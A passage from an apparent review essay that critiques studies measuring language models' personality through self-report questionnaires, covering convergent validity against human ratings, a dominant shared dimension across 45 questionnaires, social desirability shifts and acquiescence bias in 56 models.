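If self-reports and judges do share something extra, it is hard to identify. Controlling for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of a model's replies raised the correlation between self-reports and judges from .53 to .67. Contreras suggests that training gives models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. That would be an evaluative factor found only among language models.

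The items make this less convincing because a model gets a high Responsiveness score by disagreeing with 29 statements, not by claiming to be helpful. More capable models might reject sweeping statements about themselves more readily and also write replies that fit the user's situation better. If so, people should have noticed the better replies too, unless the smaller sample of replies and the noise in people's ratings hid the difference.

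### Correlations between different traits

Contreras calls one table in the paper a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it compares his five factors with the Big Five as measured by the BFI. His questionnaire and the BFI both use self-report on the same five-point scale, and they were designed to measure different traits. The table therefore has no correlations between two measures of the same trait, and arguably covers only one method.

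The two strongest of the 25 correlations between Contreras's factors and the Big Five are those of extraversion with Boldness (.53) and Responsiveness (−.47), and none of the 25 is significant after correction for multiple tests. Contreras concludes that his factors are distinct from the Big Five, but with only 25 models, the lack of significant correlations is weak evidence that the traits are unrelated. The two strongest correlations may also reflect response bias. Models agreed with both forward and reverse-keyed extraversion items, so Contreras kept only the forward ones. A model that tends to agree would then score high on extraversion and Boldness and low on Responsiveness, which would produce correlations in the directions he found.

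The text counts provide a better test, because Contreras published their correlations with all five self-reported factors. With 25 models, a correlation must reach about .40 to be significant at the 5% level. Chance alone should produce one or two significant correlations among the 30, and there are five. Four link a factor to a count meant for a different factor. For example, self-reported Guardedness predicted the number of words (.46) much better than self-reported Verbosity did (.12). The fifth has the wrong sign. Models that described themselves as more responsive used fewer exclamation marks (−.41), which Contreras had treated as an indicator of enthusiasm.

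He published only the same-trait correlations between self-reports and human ratings. The rest can be approximated from his table of standardized scores. The recalculated same-trait values, in bold, are within .07 of the published ones.

| Self-report | People: Responsiveness | People: Deference | People: Boldness | People: Guardedness | People: Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | **.24** | −.24 | .07 | .12 | .20 |
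| Deference | −.13 | **−.03** | −.32 | .48 | −.04 |
| Boldness | .11 | .21 | **.07** | −.19 | −.20 |
| Guardedness | .12 | .00 | .29 | **−.19** | .04 |
| Verbosity | −.01 | −.23 | .18 | −.05 | **.35** |

The two methods failed to converge. Same-trait correlations average .09 and different-trait correlations average .02. Ignoring signs, the different-trait correlations average .16, about what unrelated scores would produce in 25 models. Campbell and Fiske's second criterion requires a same-trait correlation to be the highest in its row and column. Only Responsiveness and Verbosity meet it, and Verbosity's lead depends on including GPT-5.4 Nano. The strongest correlation in the table is between self-reported Deference and human-rated Guardedness. In the simple model used for the rats, the general share is close to zero and the trait share is about .07.

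Within the human ratings, however, there is something like a general factor. Models that people rated as more responsive also got higher ratings for originality (r = .49) and for giving extra information (.44), and lower ratings for Guardedness (−.75). Only Deference was mostly unrelated to the other traits, with correlations no larger than .24 in absolute value.

This could be a halo effect, because each person scored all five factors after reading one reply. The correlation of −.75 is stronger than the reliabilities of the two ratings should allow (about .54), so their errors must be related, as they were in the search-dog ratings. But the two statements also overlap in meaning, because a reply that holds back can hardly address the user's situation in detail. The factor looks partly evaluative, though giving more information than someone asked for is not clearly a virtue.

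Contreras did not publish the most important correlations, those between people's ratings of one trait and judges' ratings of another. These would show whether the average agreement of .51 reflects five separate traits or one impression of how helpful a model is. If judges link Responsiveness and Guardedness as people do, human-rated Responsiveness might correlate with judge-rated Guardedness at almost −.5, nearly as strongly as with judge-rated Responsiveness (.59).

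The table of standardized scores can't fill this gap. Its judge scores correlate only about .10 with human-rated Responsiveness, while the paper reports .59, so they evidently differ from the scores in the main analysis. The paper also doesn't report the correlations needed to tell whether word counts predict people's and judges' ratings of Verbosity better than their ratings of other traits. Contreras has released his data, so someone could calculate all the missing figures without collecting more.

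### Are self-reports decoupled from behaviour?

Contreras concludes that, for four of the five factors, models' self-reports predict neither how people see them nor counts from their text. He adds that borrowed human traits can't be the reason, because he wrote the items for language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found something similar with tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. Across 17 models, test scores did not match behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlations were negative.

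The agreement between people and judges is the strongest support for his conclusion. Their ratings clearly reflect some real differences between models, which the self-reports mostly fail to predict. Low reliability alone does not explain this failure.

The prompts are a more serious limitation. Each model's score for a factor came from all 20 prompts, 16 of which were written for other factors. A question about litter boxes, for example, gives a model little chance to be guarded. When Contreras used only the four prompts written for each factor, the correlation between self-reported and human-rated Guardedness rose from −.14 to .35, while the correlation for Responsiveness fell from .18 to −.42. Neither result is reliable, because the typical model had five to nine ratings per factor in this analysis and the Responsiveness ratings had no reliability at all. But such large changes show how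 much the results could depend on the choice of prompts.

The self-reports and the ratings also measure somewhat different things under the same names, a possible case of the jingle fallacy. People judged whether a reply was specific or generic, while most of the Responsiveness items are about whether a model stays within the limits of a request. For Boldness, people judged only originality, but the scale also includes items about apologising and speaking plainly. Verbosity has one of the closest matches between items and rating statement, and also the best agreement.

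Contreras could match the self-reports and ratings more closely, as Kocielnik and colleagues did for their tasks, by having people rate each reply on the same statements the models used to rate themselves. If the self-reports still failed to predict the ratings, a mismatch in wording could not be the reason.

The 25 models are also not fully independent. Twelve come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. The three Claude models, for example, all scored at least 1.4 standard deviations above average on both Responsiveness and Deference. When Contreras left out a developer, no same-trait correlation of .20 or more changed sign, but the one for Verbosity ranged from .20 to .47. He estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

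## One shared dimension across 45 questionnaires given to 50 language models

Contreras wrote new items in case human questionnaires did not suit language models. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) supports this concern, reporting that models' answers to human questionnaires have a largely arbitrary structure, very different from that of people's answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, set aside the traits that the questionnaires are supposed to measure, and looked for whatever structure the answers had in common. They found one dominant dimension, which they named the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences.

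### How 45 questionnaires became one component

The questionnaires cover personality, emotion regulation, thinking styles, symptoms of mental illness, relationships, values and well-being. Each prompt contained one item, with the questionnaire's own instructions and answer scale, and the model replied with a number. The prompt did not specify who was answering.

Plisiecki and colleagues first reduced each questionnaire to a single score. They ran a factor analysis on the models' answers to it, or a principal components analysis if too few models had answered every item, and kept only the first factor or component. A model's score was the sum of its standardized answers, each weighted by how strongly the item depended on that factor or component. A 60-item version of the Big Five Inventory, for example, gave one score instead of the usual separate scores for the five traits.

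They then ran a principal components analysis on the table of 50 models by 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. With 45 unrelated scores and 50 models, the largest component would explain only about 8% by chance. If every pair of scores correlated equally at $r$, once all the scores pointed the same way, the first component's share would be

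$$\frac{1 + 44r}{45}$$

so a share of 47.1% corresponds to an average correlation of about .46.

The 47.1% is a share of the variance in the 45 scores, not in the answers. In the median questionnaire, the first factor or component accounted for only about 30% of the variance in the answers, so the shared dimension may account for about 14% of that variance.

The first step also favours a general dimension. If one tendency affects all of a model's answers, it will probably dominate the first factor of every questionnaire. Traits that only one questionnaire measures are more likely to appear in its later factors, which the researchers discarded. Some questionnaires also overlap in content. Four of the 45 are about anxiety, depression and similar symptoms, and another four are about inner speech or mental imagery. Closely related measures add to the first component, as the gerbils' times to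 leave the box did. But this overlap can't account for most of the component, because 32 of the 45 scores correlated with it at more than .50.

Scores on the component ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4 Pro to 8.05 for Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. The component's share of the variance implies a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the range covers about four standard deviations. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, about 2.6 standard deviations above GPT-5.4 Pro, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.52) was about 2.8 standard deviations above Gemini 2.5 Pro (−7.54). Models from the same developer can therefore score very differently, and the study can't show which differences in training or deployment are responsible.

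### Is the component evaluative?

To test whether the component is evaluative, Plisiecki and colleagues asked three psychology students to rate 300 items from 1 to 7 on six properties. The students did not know the hypothesis and had not seen the models' answers. The properties included social desirability, which is how favourably agreeing with the item would portray someone, and inner-life content, which is how much the item concerns feelings, sensations and other experiences.

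For 289 of these items, the researchers could also correlate the models' answers with the models' scores on the component. The table shows how each property relates to those correlations, first alone and then in a regression on all six properties. A positive value means models with high scores on the component tended to give higher answers to items with more of the property.

| Property of the item | Alone | With all six | 95% interval |
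|---|---|---|---|
| Social desirability | −.385 | −.406 | −.653 to −.159 |
| Inner-life content | .225 | .233 | .054 to .413 |
| Pleasantness of what it describes | −.316 | .033 | −.119 to .184 |
| Observable behaviour | −.227 | −.093 | −.257 to .072 |
| Beliefs about other people or the world | −.052 | .036 | −.126 to .199 |
| Dependence on a human body or social life | −.031 | −.011 | −.127 to .106 |

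The component is partly evaluative. Models that scored low on it, like GPT-5.4 Pro, tended to agree more with flattering statements and less with unflattering ones. But inner-life content contributed separately, which would not be expected if the component were purely evaluative. The title of the paper's first version called experience the primary axis on which models differ, but in the current version social desirability is the stronger predictor.

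Desirability alone explains only about 15% of the variance in the item correlations, and all six properties together explain 22.1%. These are shares of the differences between items, not between models. Some of the rest is probably noise, since a model's two answers correlated at only .55 when a questionnaire repeated an item. The raters also hardly agreed about which items depend on having a human life, so that property may matter more than the table suggests.

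Some of the item correlations may have the wrong sign. Seven of the ten most negative ones come from a single questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, though the items cover topics as different as acting on the spur of the moment, caring about clothes and feeling hurt by criticism. In the original questionnaire, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me", so a high number expresses disagreement. Plisiecki and colleagues do not mention reversing these answers. If they kept the original numbers, feeling hurt by criticism belongs at the emotional end of the component, and the true correlations with inner-life content and desirability could be stronger than the published ones. Reversing the whole questionnaire would not change the component itself.

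### Answering as a typical human

Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical person. If models differ mainly in how they describe themselves, they should agree more when they describe someone else. They did, and the variance between models fell by about 61%. For each item $i$, the researchers calculated the ratio

$$\pi_i = \frac{\text{variance between models under the ordinary prompt}}{\text{variance between models answering as a typical person}}$$

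The items with the highest ratios include several about imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also some about persistence and clothes.

The models therefore seem to have a similar picture of what people are like and to differ more in how they present themselves. This is weaker evidence that the differences are specifically about experience, because asking for a typical answer could make models more alike on any subject. When models answered as a typical person, items with higher ratios did lose more of their link with their questionnaire's main factor, but the rank correlation was only −.215.

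The researchers then averaged each model's ordinary answers, giving more weight to items with higher ratios. This average correlated at .864 with the component, which they take as support for the experience interpretation. But they did not reverse any items before averaging. "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" and "Feels little sympathy for others" both have high ratios, so a model raises its average by agreeing with both. The correlation may therefore partly reflect a bias toward one end of the response scale.

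A third prompt instructed models to answer about their own functional counterpart of each human state. One component still dominated, explaining 41.3% of the variance. But models' rankings on the weighted average changed considerably, with a rank correlation of only .48 between this prompt and the ordinary one. A lasting trait should not depend this much on the wording of the prompt.

### Two dimensions in the follow-up study

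*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) has since divided the component in two. Dimension A covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and questionable ambitions, and Dimension B covers warmth, absorption, meaning and inner dialogue. The researchers chose 24 items for each dimension and prepared three versions of every item: the original from a human questionnaire, a paraphrase, and a new statement on the same theme.

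In 41 of the original models, scores for the same dimension correlated at .84 across versions, while scores for different dimensions correlated at .27. If each version counts as a method, the simple model from the rat data gives a general share of .27 and a trait share of .57. This is good evidence that A and B are distinct in models' answers, but it isn't evidence that either describes behaviour. All three versions are self-reports, so the .84 is closer to reliability than to agreement between methods.

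The positive correlation between A and B is evidence against a single evaluative factor. Most A items are unflattering and most B items are flattering, so a model that presented itself as good would score low on A and high on B. In a second sample of 183 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), A and B correlated at .36, but this fell to .03 after the researchers controlled for how far each model agreed with opposite statements. Response style therefore seems to explain most of the correlation, although it was measured with only four items.

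Dimension A may itself still be evaluative. The quarter of models with the lowest A scores rated distress items much lower when answering normally (an average of .19 out of 1) than when answering as a typical person (.47). The highest quarter's two averages were close to each other, at .54 and .58. Plisiecki and colleagues compare this pattern to social desirability bias, except that the people who prepare the training data, rather than the model, manage the impression.

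The researchers compared 67 base models with further-trained versions of the same models. Scores on B rose in 62 of the 67, by .20 on average, while scores on A rose by only .04 on average, with large changes in both directions. Among the further-trained models, larger ones scored lower on A (−.42), but among base models size made little difference (.11). The researchers had not predicted this difference. They forced base models to choose a number on the scale but let most of the further-trained models reply freely, so the format may have contributed to the rise in B.

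### Matching the options for desirability

Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models detect when they are being evaluated with a Big Five questionnaire and shift toward desirable answers, much as people do. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji cite this work in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (February 2026), where they measured how large such a shift can be and tried to prevent it.

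Nine models played 50 personas with assigned levels of the Big Five. They answered as each persona once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The same 60 statements appeared in two formats. In one, the model rated each statement from 1 to 7. In the other, it chose which statement in each of 30 pairs described the persona better, and indicated by how much. The two statements in a pair measured different traits but were almost equally desirable, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". Two models had rated the statements' desirability, and their ratings of single trait words correlated at .95 with human ratings.

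Matching greatly reduced the change in the trait profiles. With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress moved all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were significant. With matched pairs, only four were significant. Scores from the pairs were somewhat less accurate, correlating less strongly with the assigned levels, though mostly still at .50 or above.

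Part of this success follows from the format itself. In the scoring model that Okada and colleagues used, a choice depends on

$$\eta = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{left}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where each $\mu$ is how well a statement describes the persona, given its level of the relevant trait. In every one of the 30 pairs, both statements come from the desirable ends of their traits or both come from the undesirable ends. If all five traits improve by the same amount, both values of $\mu$ change together and the difference stays roughly the same. The format therefore hides a flattering bias, but it would also hide a real difference between respondents who are better or worse on everything.

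The personas did differ in overall level, because Okada and colleagues gave their traits the correlations found in people, which average .31 in absolute value and always link the desirable end of one trait with the desirable end of another. If a format measured each persona's relative strengths perfectly, but not its overall level, its scores would correlate at only about .74 with the assigned levels. Some loss of accuracy was therefore likely even if the models answered the pairs perfectly.

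Okada and colleagues do not report correlations among the estimated traits, so it is unclear whether matching made the traits more distinct. Lower correlations would not show that it did, because removing the overall level lowers them even when the traits really go together. The study also shows how favorably models can present a persona when told to, which may be much more favorably than they answer an ordinary questionnaire.

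### One component and five factors

Plisiecki and colleagues found one dominant component in 50 models, whereas Contreras found five modestly correlated factors in 25 models. Both used self-reports, but their methods differed in almost every other way.

| | 50-model study | 25-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,354 from human questionnaires, many about feelings | 240 about how models behave |
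| Answers per item | Usually one | 30, averaged |
| Data in the main analysis | One score per questionnaire | Every item separately |
| Analysis | Components in order of variance explained | Five factors, rotated so that each item depends mainly on one |
| Result | 47.1% of the variance in 45 scores, for one component | 31.2% of the variance in the items, for five factors together |

Contreras deliberately wrote items about observable tendencies ("I tend to") rather than inner states ("I feel"), and he avoided human-like and self-critical wording. His questionnaire therefore contains little of the content that defines the Pinocchio dimension, so his factors could hardly show even large differences in how readily models claim distress.

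The analyses also differ because a first component gathers as much shared variance as possible into one dimension, while rotation divides it among several factors. Contreras then dropped items that loaded on more than one factor, which are the ones most likely to reflect a general tendency.

In his own factor analysis, Guardedness was almost unrelated to the other factors (.09 at most), even though the averaged scales for Guardedness and Deference correlated at −.64. The correlations among his five scales imply that the first component explains about 45% of their variance, close to the 47.1% in the larger study. But with 25 models and five unrelated scores, the largest component would explain about a third of the variance by chance, so the similarity is less impressive than it looks. Still, the two studies do not contradict each other, because both sets of answers could contain distinct dimensions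 as well as a broad tendency, such as a readiness to agree, that affects many of them.

### How one small model represents human traits

An evaluative pattern could also come from what a model has learned about people. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, using 385 traits, each a scale between opposites such as joyful and miserable. The model responded to everyday scenarios in the roles of fictional characters known for one end of a scale or the other. The researchers averaged the model's activity for each end and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for each trait.

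Two axes explained 59% of the variance in these directions. The first (37%) separated traits such as knowledgeable and diligent from ignorant and lazy. The second (22%) separated warm and kind from cold and cruel. These axes resemble the two that Rosenberg and colleagues found in people's impressions of others in 1968, one running from socially good to bad and the other from intellectually good to bad. The model thus seems to represent people in terms of good and bad, but along two dimensions rather than one.

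The relationships among traits in the model also correlated at .77 with those in people's ratings of fictional characters. Part of this match may be circular, because Geng and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the characters for their prompts. Traits that people associate with each other could share characters, which would make the traits' directions more alike. But for the 220 traits that could be compared both ways, the correlation was .78 with character names and still .64 without them.

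These axes describe how Qwen represents characters it is told to play, much as zookeepers' ideas about males describe the keepers' beliefs and not necessarily the animals. They do not show that Qwen itself is warm or competent, or that it has only two traits. The study covered only one model, so it can't show how models differ from one another, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether the axes affect Qwen's behavior. The result does suggest why different traits might correlate in personas and in model judges' ratings. A model that associates kindness with cheerfulness could portray a kind persona as cheerful, or rate a kind reply as cheerful, without much evidence of cheerfulness.

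### Why more questionnaires cannot settle the question

In the simple model, scores for different traits obtained by the same method correlate at $g + m$, the general share plus the method share. All 45 questionnaires rely on models' numerical answers about themselves, so they arguably count as one method. If so, the average correlation of about .46 estimates only the sum. The general share could be anywhere from zero to .46, with the method share making up the rest. Giving the models another 45 questionnaires would estimate the sum more precisely but wouldn't separate the two shares. Rewording the items, as in the follow-up study, removes the effects of particular sentences but not those of self-report.

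The Gavagai scale, one of the questionnaires in the set, could narrow the possible explanations for the component. Its items use an invented word, so they have no real subject. Plisiecki and colleagues do not discuss its result, but they have released every questionnaire's correlation with the component. If the Gavagai scale's correlation is high, the component must partly reflect how models answer regardless of content.

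Estimating the general share requires a second method. In Contreras's data, self-reports of one trait and people's ratings of another correlated at about zero on average, so any general tendency in the self-reports did not carry over to the ratings. But his items and prompts hardly touched on feelings or distress. A better test would collect all 50 models' replies to users who ask about setbacks, mistakes and moods, and have people rate how often the replies describe the model as having feelings and how favourably they present it. If models' positions on the Pinocchio dimension predicted those ratings, the dimension would be more than method variance.

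## A response bias in 56 language models that can imitate traits

Researchers can measure one part of the method share using self-report alone, by asking about the same trait in opposite directions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 language models and two large samples of people to look for a directional response bias. The best-known form of this bias in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, for which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimated effect of about 10%.

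Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Each model counted as one respondent and was given no persona. It received each item in a new conversation, and its most probable answer was recorded. The 29 instruments were the five trait scales of the 300-item IPIP-NEO, 21 self-report scales related to risk-taking, and three behavioural tasks. The human comparison data came from 20,993 people who had answered the IPIP-NEO and 1,507 who had completed the risk instruments.

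### The forward-reverse test

"I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but a respondent who agrees with everything accepts both. Meyer and colleagues write respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

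where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ error. The key $k_j$ is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items, so it changes the direction of the trait's effect but not of the bias. The expected average is $\theta_i + b_i$ on forward items and $2m - \theta_i + b_i$ on reverse items. Half the difference between the two averages, added to the midpoint, estimates the trait. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias.

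Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, a model averages 4.2 on forward items and 3.8 on reverse items. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. The model is close to neutral on the trait, but its answers are one point too high on average.

With many respondents, the correlation between the two averages shows which source of variation dominates. Differences in the trait move the averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them together. If trait and bias are independent and error is negligible, the correlation is

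$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of the bias and the trait. It follows that bias accounts for a share of $(1 + \rho)/2$ of the variation between respondents. A correlation of −1 means that only the trait varies, +1 that only the bias varies, and zero that both vary equally.

| Correlation of forward and reverse averages | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
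|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | .73 | .64 | .81 | .61 | .68 |
| 51 models, without constant responders | .63 | .57 | .74 | .55 | .59 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

By this formula, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation among models and 9–16% among people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number, but the correlations remain clearly positive without them. The correlations also hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items without negative wording, so negation doesn't explain the result.

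The statistical model treats trait and bias as independent, but they can't be fully independent on a five-point scale. A language model that answers 5 to everything has a bias of 2.0 and a trait estimate of 3, so a strong bias pushes the trait estimate toward the midpoint. Some language models might differ more in their traits if their answers were less biased.

### How the choice of items produces a profile

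Before averaging the answers, researchers normally reverse the scores on reverse-keyed items. If a proportion $p$ of the items are reverse-keyed, the expected score is

$$T_i = \theta_i + (1 - 2p)\,b_i$$

The model in the example would score 4.2 on a scale with only forward items, 2.2 on one with only reverse items, and 3.2 on a balanced scale. A researcher could therefore make the same model look high, low or average on the trait by choosing the items. Using forward items for agreeableness and reverse items for neuroticism would make any model that tends to agree look warm and calm.

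The bias can also create a general dimension. Suppose bias accounts for 85% of the variation and carries over fully from one scale to another, and the traits are unrelated. If we ignore error, two scales with only forward items would correlate at .85, and a forward scale would correlate with a reverse scale at −.85. Two balanced scales would not correlate. The correlations among Contreras's five scales, each keyed in a single direction, have the signs this kind of bias would produce.

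Meyer and colleagues use the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which the trait and the bias favor opposite answers. Across the 29 instruments, this proportion correlated at −.95 with how strongly the items agreed with one another in models, compared with −.41 in people. In models, the average correlation between items was .61 on instruments keyed almost entirely in one direction and close to zero on balanced instruments. On the instruments keyed almost entirely in one direction, Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of internal consistency, was between .85 and .96, which psychologists would usually accept as evidence of a coherent trait.

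The near-zero correlations strongly suggest that high internal consistency in a one-directional questionnaire is weak evidence about a model's traits. They don't show that every balanced scale is useless, because a 60-item scale whose items correlate at only .05 on average still has an alpha of .76.

The 81–90% applies to answers to forward or reverse items taken separately, not to final scores. The IPIP-NEO's neuroticism scale has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so only a tenth of each model's bias remains in the final score. Under the simple equation, bias would account for about 5% of the variance in those scores, ignoring error. Serapio-García and colleagues used the same questionnaire, so a tendency to agree can't easily explain why different traits correlated so highly in their simulated respondents, but a tendency to give desirable answers could.

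To show the effect on individual models, Meyer and colleagues scored 14 of the instruments twice, once from forward items and once from reverse items. The average absolute bias across these instruments ranged from .15 to .99 in models, compared with .09 for the average person. The bias was larger on the risk instruments (.51) than on the personality scales (.30).

### Choices between gambles

In a behavioural task, a model might choose between a safe option and a risky one, labelled A and B. If the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B, a model that tends to choose risk switches labels, while a model biased towards the label B chooses B every time. Varying the labels therefore separates risk-taking from label bias, just as reversing questionnaire items separates a trait from a response bias.

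Meyer and colleagues found the same loss of consistency in balanced tasks as in balanced questionnaires, and one task had an alpha of −.52. A preference for one label would produce a negative value, because a model that always chooses B looks adventurous on half the problems and cautious on the other half. If the risky option always had the same label, that model would look consistently adventurous or cautious.

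This is a useful warning for anyone who checks self-reports against behavioural tasks, but it rests on only three tasks. In one of them, the position of the risky option also depended on whether the gambles involved gains or losses. A model that avoids risk with gains but accepts it to escape losses, as people often do, could seem to have a label preference.

The bias in tasks may also differ from the bias in questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within one questionnaire or one type of instrument, and less stable between self-reports and tasks. In the statistical model used for the rats, much of this bias therefore belongs to the method share $m$ rather than the general share $g$. It could make 45 questionnaires resemble each other without making any of them predict choices between gambles. The forward-reverse test examines one instrument at a time,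 so it doesn't show whether language models that report taking risks also choose riskier gambles.

### Three sources of a general dimension

A model's answers could share a general dimension because the model tends to agree or disagree regardless of an item's content, gives desirable answers, or claims or denies having experiences. For each tendency, the table shows how strongly a model with more of it than other models should agree with four kinds of item. Keying and desirability are separate because a reverse-keyed item for an undesirable trait describes something desirable.

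| Item | Answering toward agreement | Answering desirably | Claiming experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable trait, forward: "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" | More | More | More |
| Desirable trait, reverse: "Feels little sympathy for others" | More | Less | Less |
| Undesirable trait, forward: "I am feeling anxious" | More | Less | More |
| Undesirable trait, reverse: "I am feeling relaxed" | More | More | More |

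A tendency to disagree, to give undesirable answers or to deny experience would reverse the corresponding column. The first two tendencies should affect answers to items that don't mention feelings, but the third should not.

Balanced keying removes the effect of agreement from a trait score but not the effect of desirability. A model that answers desirably scores high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism with both forward- and reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues point out that they therefore count desirable answering as trait variance. The 10–19% of variation that they attribute to traits could include an evaluative factor, which the forward-reverse test can't detect.

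Testing for one would require correlating the balanced trait scores with each other and checking whether the signs of the correlations follow the traits' desirability. The researchers have published their cleaned data, and desirability ratings are easy to collect. Okada and colleagues had two models rate the desirability of 100 statements from the same item pool on a scale from 1 to 9, thirty times each, and the models' average ratings correlated at .993.

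However, agreement and desirability may be hard to separate in practice. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha and colleagues report that GPT-4's shift toward desirable answers fell from .81 points to .38 when they reverse-keyed every item, which suggests that part of the shift depended on the direction of the items. Keying every item positively did not significantly change the shift. If a simple tendency to agree had caused the part that depended on item direction, positive keying should have increased the shift, unless most items were already keyed that way.

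Items that assume human experience cause a different problem for the forward-reverse test. A model that denies having feelings rejects both "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed". The test would count this as a bias toward disagreement, even though the model is answering consistently. A model may also reject both "I like to go to parties" and its opposite because both assume a human life. Some of the 81–90% could therefore reflect whether a model claims to have human experiences.

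That can't explain a preference for option B in a gamble, so it is unlikely to account for all the bias. Pairs of opposite statements without human content would help measure its contribution. For example, a model could rate "My answers are usually short" and "My answers are usually long". A model that tends to disagree will reject both, while a model that merely denies experience can accept one of them.

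The origin of the bias is also unclear. Meyer and colleagues doubt that it comes from training models to please users, because this should make all of them agree too much, and some lean toward low answers instead. This is evidence against training having the same effect on every model, but developers train their models differently, which could bias some toward high answers and others toward low ones. The study did not include base models, which could show whether the bias exists before this training.

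### Agreement in the 45-questionnaire study

Plisiecki and colleagues did not rule out that a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content may have contributed to the component that explained 47.1% of the variance in their questionnaire scores. They did not compare forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items or measure how often models agreed with opposite statements.

The desirability and inner-life ratings also can't rule out that models with high scores simply agreed more with everything. The ratings explain why some items correlate more strongly with the component than others, but this kind of agreement would shift all the items together, so it would not appear in the effect of any rated property. The ratings do suggest that agreement isn't the whole explanation, since a uniform tendency to agree would not produce the links with desirability and inner-life content.

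The items most strongly correlated with the component suggest that it largely reflects agreement. Those with the strongest positive correlations include items as different as being overwhelmed by emotion and regarding colleagues as friends. Nine of the ten with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales and the Psychological Well-Being Scales, on which low numbers mean agreement. If high numbers mean agreement on the other scales, models with high component scores agreed more with 19 of these 20 items, all except one about staying calm. However, most of the 20 items concern feelings or thoughts, so a readiness to claim experience could also produce much of this pattern.

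In the follow-up study, Plisiecki and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that Dimension A, which covers distress and personal flaws, correlated at .89 with acquiescence. Among the items that marked this dimension most clearly, agreeing raised the score on 226 and disagreeing raised it on only 14. With so few reverse-keyed items, it was hard to tell a model that reports distress from one that agrees with most statements.

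Their new inventory reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so by the formula above, two thirds of a model's bias remains in its score. The control for agreement that nearly removed the correlation between Dimensions A and B uses two pairs of opposite statements. One pair is the statements about feeling anxious and feeling relaxed, so this control may also remove some of the difference between models that claim feelings and models that deny them.

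The best evidence for a separate stance toward experience comes from comparing models' normal answers with those they give as a typical person. On the original distress items, the 12 models with the lowest Dimension A scores averaged .07 out of 1 in agreement when they answered normally and .41 when they answered as a typical person. A fixed tendency to disagree should lower both figures. In the new study, models with lower A scores also showed a larger gap between the two kinds of answer (−.67), and controlling for agreement left this link nearly unchanged (−.62). The link is partly built in because the gap and the A score use some of the same answers, but that overlap can't explain the models' agreement with distress items when they answer as a typical person.

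### Small open models and the strongest models

Most of the models in the study by Meyer and colleagues are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The median size in their comparison of smaller and larger models was only 7.5 billion parameters. Among the 46 open models, bias fell slightly as size increased, but none of the correlations for the five traits (−.14 to −.25) was significant. The strongest has a 95% confidence interval from about −.50 to .04, so size could matter moderately or not at all. A trend between 1 and 70 billion parameters is also weak evidence about much larger models.

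The proprietary models were less biased than the open models, averaging .23 compared with .48 across the instruments scored both ways. On the Big Five, the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The typical proprietary model was about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

Meyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range. They base this on a comparison with the average person, which they prefer because averaging removes noise from people's answers. But averaging also cancels real biases, since some people lean toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so an average of thousands of people will look less biased than most of those individuals. The comparison with individual people is fairer, although noise makes their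 bias look somewhat larger than it is.

Other studies that find large artefacts also tested only small models. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts that differed in form but not in meaning, and reported that prompt effects dominated any psychological signal.

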